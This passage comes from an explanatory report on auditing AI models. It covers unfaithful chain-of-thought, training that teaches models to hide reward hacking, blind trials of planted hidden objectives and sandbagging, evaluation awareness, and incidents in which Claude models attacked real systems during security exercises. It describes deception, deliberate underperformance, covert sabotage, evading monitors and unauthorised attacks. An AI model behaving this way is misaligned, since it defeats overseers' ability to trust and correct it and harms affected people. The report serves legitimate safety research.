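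*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, was an early test of whether models' explanations mention the cues that influence their answers. It used GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the correct option in every worked example was "A". These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported an answer the cue had favoured, and only one mentioned the cue.

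For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tried six kinds of hint on two models that, unlike those above, had been trained specifically to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings where a shortcut earned full marks for a wrong answer. The models learned to take the shortcut on more than 99% of prompts, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

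At these rates, how much an auditor can learn from a model's written reasoning depends on how many decisions there are to read. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a hint did or did not sway a certain answer, and the model discloses 25% of the hints that sway it. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the probability that the hint mattered falls only from 50% to 43%. But if the same hint swayed 20 answers, each with an independent 25% chance of disclosure, the chance that none of them mentions it is about 0.3%. Reading the reasoning is therefore a reasonable way to discover a common habit, but it does little to clear an individual decision. With a disclosure rate of 2%, it works poorly for both purposes, since the chance that none of the 20 answers mentions the hint is about two-thirds.

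### Training on written reasoning

When a model reveals bad behaviour in its reasoning, a developer may be tempted to penalise it for this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of training directly on the reasoning.

The estimate concerns *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. It comes from a small existing training run, not part of any product, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

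These figures are easier to compare as counts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some number of tasks at the start, and that actual hacking rose by the same 26% as the signs of it:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by a quarter. The number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, so most of the drop in vocabulary must have come from the model writing less about hacking, either when it did hack or when it only considered it. A monitor that read every chain of thought carefully would still have caught nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end, but it would have missed about four times as many as at the start.

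Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change, although one small run and one comparison can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. Auditors can ask a developer whether anything in training rewarded or punished the content of the reasoning. They can't determine this from the transcripts alone, because reasoning that never mentions shortcuts could come from a model that takes none or from one that has learned not to mention them.

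### When a model has to reason in writing

Following a hint is easy, so the models in the hint experiments had no need to write about it. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a good argument that dangerous behaviour is often hard. A language model passes each word through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before producing the next word. If a task needs more steps, the model has to store intermediate results in the text it writes. Planning to break into a company's network and cover the tracks may well need that much reasoning. In the team's experiments, models that had to reason in writing could learn to evade a monitor only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

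I find this persuasive for many of the most serious risks, but it holds only if the harmful part of the task is the hard part.

Claude could not solve the cosine problem but could easily copy the user's answer, and its written working hid the copying. Similarly, a lender's language model might need long written reasoning to analyse an applicant's accounts but might mark the applicant down for their postcode without any.

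The argument also requires that the model use what it writes, which researchers can test by changing the text. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted faults into the reasoning of 13 models on mathematical problems and let the models finish. Small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy when the faults were arithmetic errors, so they were clearly relying on the text. Superfluous steps reduced accuracy by at most 6%. Larger models lost much less accuracy from the arithmetic errors, which is harder to interpret. They may have corrected the faulty step, or they may have worked out the answer internally and made little use of the text.

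Models can do a fair amount of reasoning without writing it down. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it internally identified the state as Texas and then answered "Austin", all while producing a single word. It also planned rhymes. In about half of the poems that Lindsey and colleagues examined, they found features for a possible rhyme word before Claude had started the line. When they inserted features for a different word at that point in 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the new word 70% of the time.

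Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model may therefore be able to do a task without written reasoning even if last year's model could not. Some models can also change their written reasoning when instructed to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist.

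Developers can check how far the argument applies to a particular model by giving it the same tasks with and without room to write out its reasoning. If the model succeeds only when it can write, a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of catching the important steps, provided that training has not taught the model to disguise them. The monitor may miss those steps entirely if the model succeeds either way. Developers would have to repeat the check for each new model, using tasks close to the behaviour they are worried about, because a model that needs written reasoning for a long proof may not need it to detect that it is being tested.

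## Blind trials: can auditors find a fault planted on purpose?

Auditors usually do not know in advance what they are looking for, while researchers who use probes, feature lists or a model's written reasoning often do. In a blind trial, one group plants a fault in a model and another investigates the model without knowing what the fault is. The first group then compares the auditors' report with the fault it planted.

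Suppose somebody alters our lender's network so that it refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than a year. An auditor who reports this rule has found the fault. The audit is much less useful if the rule is only one of fifty suspicious patterns reported, or if the auditor also reports a fault in the unaltered network. Organisers can measure such false alarms by including sound models, or by checking each report against the model.

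Four recent trials used very different auditors and models:

- Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how four teams of researchers investigated one language model that had a hidden objective.
- Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, where one team had to work out which of five language models were underperforming on purpose.
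- Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave 56 language models hidden behaviours and had an AI agent audit them.
- Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare.

| Trial | Access | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | Model and training data for three teams; no training data for the fourth | 3 of 4 teams | Not measured (no sound model) |
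| Underperformance, first phase | Outputs and internal activity | 1 of 5 models judged correctly | 3 of 3 sound models |
| Underperformance, second phase | The same, plus further training of the models | 2 of 5 models judged correctly | 2 of 3 sound models |
| 56 language models | Varied by tool | 35.5% of runs with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Not measured (no sound model, ten guesses per run) |
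| 32 stroke models | Queries only | 69 of 72 runs | 60% of checkable reports failed the check |

The success rates do not rank the auditors, because some tasks were much harder than others.

### A hidden objective

During a chatbot's training, a second model, called a reward model, scores its answers in imitation of human judgement. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors and trained it to exploit 47 of them. Claude then also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing the reward model. The researchers also trained it never to admit this aim.

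The teams first investigated freely. The organisers then told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to find its cause and anything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams gave the right cause and identified the 52 errors. Each had found the small part of the training data that described them. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse-autoencoder features that became active. One feature responded to text about reward-model errors and led the team to the documents. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar to the same sentence worked equally well, so the result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that this method can extract a secret from the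 model.

The features did better on a harder problem, which was to find out why the model had put chocolate in an omelette recipe. A search for text similar to the recipe returned only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

The trial involved only one model and four teams, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams. The trial may also have been easier than a real audit, because a few documents in the training data explained everything that was wrong with the model.

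### Models that underperform on purpose

A model is *sandbagging* when it hides its abilities during a test. Mahran proved that a model could in principle imitate a weaker one so well that no test of its replies would reveal the difference. The contest at the AI Security Institute tested how close researchers could come to this in practice.

The organisers trained two of the five models to do worse unless the input contained a kind of password, which they could use to confirm that the models still had the ability. One of these models, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, and the other, Oak, only on a set of computer-security exercises. The other three models had no such fault, but the organisers gave two of them odd, harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

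In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes for deception. They concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. They were right about Oak but also flagged all three sound models, one of which was a copy of a small model that the organisers had given them as a trusted reference. The organisers had padded the copy with layers that did nothing, so it looked like a larger model that was doing suspiciously badly. The auditors put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. (They had a reason to exaggerate, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to win.)

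In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models. They took one correct solution to a problem from a test, trained a model on it, and measured how much its score on that test rose. Cedar's score rose greatly, and they correctly flagged it. They ran out of time to try this on the computer-security exercises, so they wrongly cleared Oak. Taylor and colleagues later showed that the method would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by 35 percentage points.

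The researchers examined ten methods in all, some of them only after they knew the answers. The results were roughly as follows:

- Reading transcripts and varying the prompts failed. Cedar made the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model, and some harmless models improved as much as the sandbagging ones when the prompt changed.
- Probes for deception pointed correctly to Cedar, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them enough to act on them. Probes trained to detect sandbagging itself would have been about as useful.
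- Sparse autoencoders, and adding noise to a model's weights, gave some promising signs afterwards. It is unclear whether either would have helped a team that did not already know the answers.
- Training on a correct example from the same test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training on a different test worked on Cedar but not on Oak, which underperformed too selectively. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not help at all.

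Even the most successful method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. One model that was not sandbagging gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions after the same training, so a gain does not prove that a model was hiding something. But a developer who only needs to know what a model can do could train every model on a correct example and use the higher score, without deciding which models were sandbagging. Somebody would have to write the correct example, which may be impossible for open-ended research, and a model deliberately hiding an ability might resist the training in ways that these models did not.

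### Fifty-six models and one agent

The contest had only two faulty models and one team of auditors, too few to give a reliable success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues used 56 models and replaced the human auditors with an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. They trained each behaviour into a language model in two ways, from example conversations and from documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

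The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Behaviours that appeared in nearly every reply, such as flattery, were easy to find this way.

The three best tools were black-box and forced the model out of its usual role. One made it continue raw text, another made it write the user's next message, and the third supplied the first words of its reply. When the agent had to operate these tools by itself, they made no difference (34.5–35.0%). But when a second language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and gave the agent the results, the agent's success rate rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% respectively.

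One model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, which an auditor is unlikely to guess. But when a tool made the model write users' messages, some of the users it invented introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The auditing agent then introduced itself the same way and saw the feedback change. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of this model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools for looking inside the model helped.

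Tools that produced good evidence often failed to help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. They found several reasons for it:

- The agent often didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw-text completion without the extra help, it never tried it.
- Some tools sent it after false leads. One was supposed to make the model more honest by altering its internal activity, but the model often confessed to faults it did not have. The agent's success fell to 22.3%.
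- Sometimes the agent saw the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. Summaries of one model's conversations described its enthusiasm growing from message to message, which was exactly the planted behaviour, and the agent reported that the model was flattering the user.

A stronger agent might well close some of this gap, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from the most capable model available. The same problem hurt the human auditors at the AI Security Institute, who had probe results pointing to Cedar but didn't rely on them. Testing a tool by itself can therefore overstate how much it will help an audit.

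The scoring was also generous. The agent could submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a full success even if nine of them were wrong, so a developer can learn little from these figures about how far to trust any single guess.

### Stroke models

Liu and Yang did count false alarms. They used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, for each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. They kept these eight models as clean copies and made three faulty versions of each. One version underestimated the risk for a certain group of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had an abrupt jump in predicted risk at a certain age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

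The models expressed each predicted risk $p$ as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The first kind of faulty model subtracted 1.0 from the log-odds of everyone in the group, so a prediction that should have been 50% became 27%.

GPT-6 Astra's only access to each model was through code it wrote to submit invented patients and receive predictions. A typical audit took 16 minutes. GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. For each model, either all three runs found the fault or none did, so the result amounts to 23 of 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The fault it missed was the smallest of the reversals.

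A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24. They knew which three kinds of fault to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors, whereas Astra had to devise its own search and rely on its own medical knowledge. But Astra was prompted to report these three kinds of fault, so the trial does not show how well it would have found a kind that nobody had mentioned. A hospital that knows which faults it is worried about may do just as well with a script, which is cheaper to run and easier to check.

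### What counted as a false alarm

Astra reported 1,132 problems. A program could check 1,089 of them against the models, and 655 of those (60%) failed the check. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail.

Most of these reports described something real. To pass, a reported jump had to change the average log-odds by at least 0.25, which would take a risk of 50% to 56%. Afterwards, Liu and Yang looked at why reports had failed:

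| Reason for failing | Reports |
|---|---|
| Present in the reported direction and at least half the reported size, but too small to pass | 412 |
| True of at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

Of the 412 small irregularities, 409 were jumps in two kinds of model built from decision trees. A tree splits patients by criteria such as whether they are over 71, so its prediction has to jump at 71. Averaging hundreds of trees leaves many small jumps. The jumps Astra reported had a median size of 0.15, enough to move a risk from 50% to 54%, and about one in eight was smaller than 0.05. Astra listed about 20 problems per run for models of these kinds and fewer than two for logistic regression, which has no such jumps.

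Only 15% of the checkable reports therefore described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model at all. That is a much better record than 60% suggests, although they chose these categories after seeing the results. A hospital would still have to decide which of twenty true statements about its model mattered.

The long lists also make it hard to tell a faulty model from a clean one. Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. Suppose that one model in ten has a fault as large as the planted ones, and that Astra always lists something for a faulty model. Then a model with a list of problems has about an 11% chance of being faulty, compared with 10% before the audit. If the hospital looks only at the first problem on the list, and only when that problem passes the check, the chance rises to about 30%, because the first problem passed in only 6 of the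 24 clean runs. Liu and Yang reasonably recommend that a program check every report before a person reads it.

### Does an auditor need to see inside?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor cannot try every input, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of, and outputs alone rarely show where a fault comes from. The trials support their case more strongly for some kinds of access than for others.

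The evidence is clearest for further training as a way to find a planted fault. Every black-box method the auditors tried failed on Cedar, but training it on a single example exposed it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that the promising methods need deeper access than outside testers often get. Access to the training data also seems to have been decisive in Anthropic's trial, though only one team had to work without it. A developer could grant this kind of outside-the-box access without showing anybody the weights.

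The evidence for studying internal activity is weaker. In the AuditBench trial, tools that did this raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the other models they made little difference or lowered it, and the best black-box tools did better overall. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* later tested two new methods on the same collection of models, and they did about equally well. One analysed how training had changed the weights, and the other compared the scores that two models gave to possible next words.

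*Pando* (2026) gives a reason to doubt some earlier successes of white-box tools. A tool can seem to have read something inside the model when it only prompted the auditor to ask better questions, which could have revealed the behaviour without it. The researchers trained language models to follow known decision rules and controlled whether the models explained themselves faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, ordinary questioning matched or beat every white-box method. White-box tools helped only when they picked out the features that mattered to the decision.

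For small scoring models, seeing the weights seems to add very little, and being able to run code matters far more. In an earlier experiment with simulated patients, Liu and Yang (2026, *Computation, not weight access*) had Astra look for planted relationships in networks of up to 38,401 weights. When it could run code, it found them in all 39 runs, 27 with the weights and 12 with only the predictions, and it raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. When it had to read the weights without running code, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights.

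This result probably does not extend to language models. A stroke model has 25 inputs, most of them yes-or-no, and an auditor can vary each in turn. One of the planted faults affected only the 1% of patients who were unconscious, and Astra found it every time, presumably because it could query the model about unconscious patients. A language model has no such list of inputs, and in the worst case no feasible number of queries will find a well-hidden trigger.

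"Black-box" access can also mean more than the use of a product's chat window. The successful tools in the AuditBench trial had to control the exact format of the model's input, which an auditor with only a chat window may not be able to do. The method that compared next-word scores needs grey-box access.

Casper and colleagues therefore seem to be right that queries are not enough, at least when a model may be hiding what it can do. But an auditor bargaining with a developer should probably ask for the training data and permission to train the model before asking to study the model's internal activity. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum and ask when an auditor needs more. For a scoring model with a few dozen inputs, black-box access may be enough to find a large fault in the predictions. It is still unclear whether searching with the model's gradients would help auditors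 find faults in a language model, because neither the AuditBench trial nor the stroke trial included such a search and the AI Security Institute's rules prohibited it in the first phase.

### Planted faults and natural ones

The main weakness of all four trials is that somebody planted the faults, and the success rate depends on how they did it. In the AuditBench trial, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% for models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that the training method strongly affects how readable a planted fault is. Nobody knows which method, if any, produces faults like those that arise by accident.

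Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small, recognisable part of its internal activity, whereas a fault that develops over months may be more spread out. The faults in the stroke models were also large, and the prompt had named all three kinds. But planted faults may also be harder to find, because the organisers can train a model to conceal them. Taylor and colleagues trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so neither model had to work out when or how to do it. A model that began to underperform deliberately without such training might have to reason about it in writing, where a monitor could read it.

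In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected thousands of odd replies from ordinary language models and looked for the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a line of code that picks a random number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the code returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually answered 2 to 9. The inputs were named "max" and "min", and Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies with these names, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

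The researchers then had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools for reading internal activity than with the conversation alone, although all three had helped in earlier trials with planted faults. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because a planted behaviour often shows up inside the model as a concept unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of Gemma's mistake was already in the prompt. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one led to the other.

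This result makes it risky to assume that success with planted faults will carry over to natural behaviour. It does not show that the tools are useless for auditing natural behaviour, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding an unknown fault.

An auditor also cannot infer from a high success rate how many natural faults remain. Suppose an auditor finds 96% of planted faults and also reports 12 natural ones. If natural faults are equally easy to find, there were probably 12 or 13 in total, and the auditor has missed at most one. If they are only a quarter as easy to find, there were about 50, and the auditor has missed about 38. The trial cannot show which estimate is right, because only the planted faults are known in advance. Even the "clean" stroke models were called clean only because nobody had planted a fault in them. In six runs, the first problem Astra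 listed passed the check, and some of those problems may have been real faults from the original training.

More realistic planted faults would improve these trials. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes judging a planted-fault model by several measures of realism as well as by whether it shows the intended behaviour, and finds that these measures correlate with how easy the model is to audit. Among other things, it recommends blending the altered model's weights with those of the original. But the measures are only proxies for realism, and the paper warns that optimising for them too hard could produce models that score well but are no more realistic.

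## Experiments: do models behave differently when tested?

An auditor looking for a fault, planted or natural, usually assumes that the model would behave the same way if nobody were auditing it. A language model that recognises a test may not. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and it can mention the test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway, so researchers measure three things separately:

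| What the model does | Usual measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tells tests from real use | Ask it to sort transcripts, or ask what a task is for | The question may prompt the suspicion |
| Says so | Count mentions in its chain of thought | It may suspect a test and not write this down |
| Acts on it | Strengthen or weaken the suspicion, then compare behaviour | The change may affect other things too |

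Measures of whether a model recognises a test can differ widely even for one model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 simulated computer-security exercises that were really alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's chain of thought raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, the model correctly identified its purpose in 45% of runs.

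### Recognising a test

Most work on the subject starts from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. They scored the answers by the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats. The models were also far better than chance at working out what a test was meant to measure.

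Some tests are easy to recognize, such as those that use multiple-choice exam questions. Also, a model that can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use when asked may never consider whether it is being tested while it works on a task.

### Saying so

In December 2026, AISI reported on its tests of unreleased models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The same figure appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). It includes cases where the model raised the possibility without concluding that it was being tested.

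A low count is harder to interpret. According to Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or it may have written down fewer of its suspicions. AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

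Researchers can examine a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects it is being tested, even when it doesn't write this down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic found such unwritten suspicion in about 29% of test transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also scored whether the suspicion seemed to affect what the model did. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the suspicion to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) notes that 43% of transcripts reached 6, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how, or how much, the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. The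 objection is fair, because a model that behaved better when it suspected a test and a model that merely added a remark about being tested might both score 6.

### Suppressing awareness

To measure the effect, researchers have to change the model's awareness while leaving the test alone. One way is to

1. record the model's internal activity on texts that look like tests and on similar texts that look like real use,
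2. subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction $v$ associated with being tested,
3. run the model on the test while subtracting some multiple of that direction from its activity, so that $h$ becomes $h - \alpha v$,
4. compare how often it misbehaves with and without the subtraction.

For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of awareness that it was being tested. Claude then misbehaved more often in some tests, although Anthropic still considered it an improvement on earlier models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, cite Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 as models whose awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn (2025)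 wrote that removing awareness increased covert misbehaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

These experiments are better evidence than a count of suspicious remarks, but the direction $v$ may represent more than awareness of being tested. Texts that look like tests probably also contain more artificial details and more temptations to misbehave. Subtracting $v$ could therefore make the model less likely to notice that an action is harmful, and it would then misbehave more for a reason unrelated to being tested. As a control, researchers can subtract a random direction of the same size to see whether any disturbance of that strength has a similar effect, but this doesn't rule out that subtracting $v$ removed two concepts at once. Conversely, a small effect may only mean that the model was still aware it was being tested.

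Outside auditors can rarely run such experiments, because the experiments require white-box access. Apollo Research (2026) argues that auditors should have that access for this purpose, and notes that the alignment evaluations of Mythos Preview included this kind of steering.

### Telling the model that it is being tested

Anyone who can write a prompt can try something simpler. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one sentence at the top: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The share of runs in which the model took the shortcut changed as follows:

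| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This experiment took a couple of days and used a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But the drop from 34% to 7% is large, and the model's predecessor showed almost no drop.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large difference. A false description of the purpose moved the success rate in the opposite direction from a true one.

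These results may not conflict. The sentence that peralice added tells the model both that it is being tested and that the test measures behaviour, so the model could easily infer that cheating would count against it. A model that takes the same exercise for a test of skill might continue despite a warning to finish the task.

Hsu and Arnesen also compared the tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models they studied did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was about. Awareness of being tested therefore doesn't always improve a model's results, and a developer who assumes that every test result is too good may also be mistaken.

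Comparing the runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't is much less informative. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a fictional research job that it had objected to. The model secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible evaluation and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. With so few runs, the true rate of sabotage could be anywhere from about 50 percentage points higher to 35 points lower when the model mentions an evaluation. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, since whatever made a run look artificial could have affected the sabotage directly.

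### Behaviour that depends on who is asking

A model may also respond to clues about the person it is working for. In a study published with the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities and 70 ordinary Americans. Claude saw the user's email address and a short note about their work, then did tasks unrelated to the user's identity, such as estimating its chance of solving a hard problem or grading another answer.

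On average, the well-known AI people made little difference. Compared with ordinary users, they lowered Claude's confidence that it would do what it had said by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving a hard problem by 1.5 points, and its grades by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. These differences were too consistent to be chance, and they were larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious.

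The researchers then compared Askell with four control identities on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. GLM-5.2, the only other model tested with all 280 identities, reacted most strongly to a different AI safety figure, so the comparison may understate how much some models respond to particular people.

In the main experiment, a judge found a reference to an evaluation in only 1.5% of 14,066 reasoning traces and a reference to recognising the user in 0.84%. For both Claude models, the judge could read only summaries of the reasoning. Across the wider set, references to the user were much more common in older models' traces. They appeared in 64% of traces from GLM-4.6 but in fewer than 3% from the latest GPT and Claude models, whose behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception to this pattern, at 63%.

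This may not be evaluation awareness. A model could treat a famous safety researcher as a sign of a test, or it could just be more careful around an expert. Auditors face a similar problem either way. A test that uses made-up names and companies would miss any behaviour that depends on a real one, and reading the chain of thought would probably not reveal that the test had missed it. The shifts Transluce measured were mostly harmless, and nobody has shown that a model withholds dangerous behaviour from safety researchers in this way.

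### Taking the real world for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real setting as a simulation. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

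The models went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not, and took actions that affected real systems.
- An internal research model spent a long time checking, and decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on.
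- Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised this.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth.

Anthropic first said that the models appeared to have attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew this claim and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise the same evidence as real when Anthropic showed it to them piece by piece, without the preceding transcript. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real and let the model continue,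 Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, although it had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. The model's reasoning, quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, described the website it was using as probably real but still treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

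Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the worst of these runs in a simulation, starting just before the attack, when the model was working from a summary of what it had done so far. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

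With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

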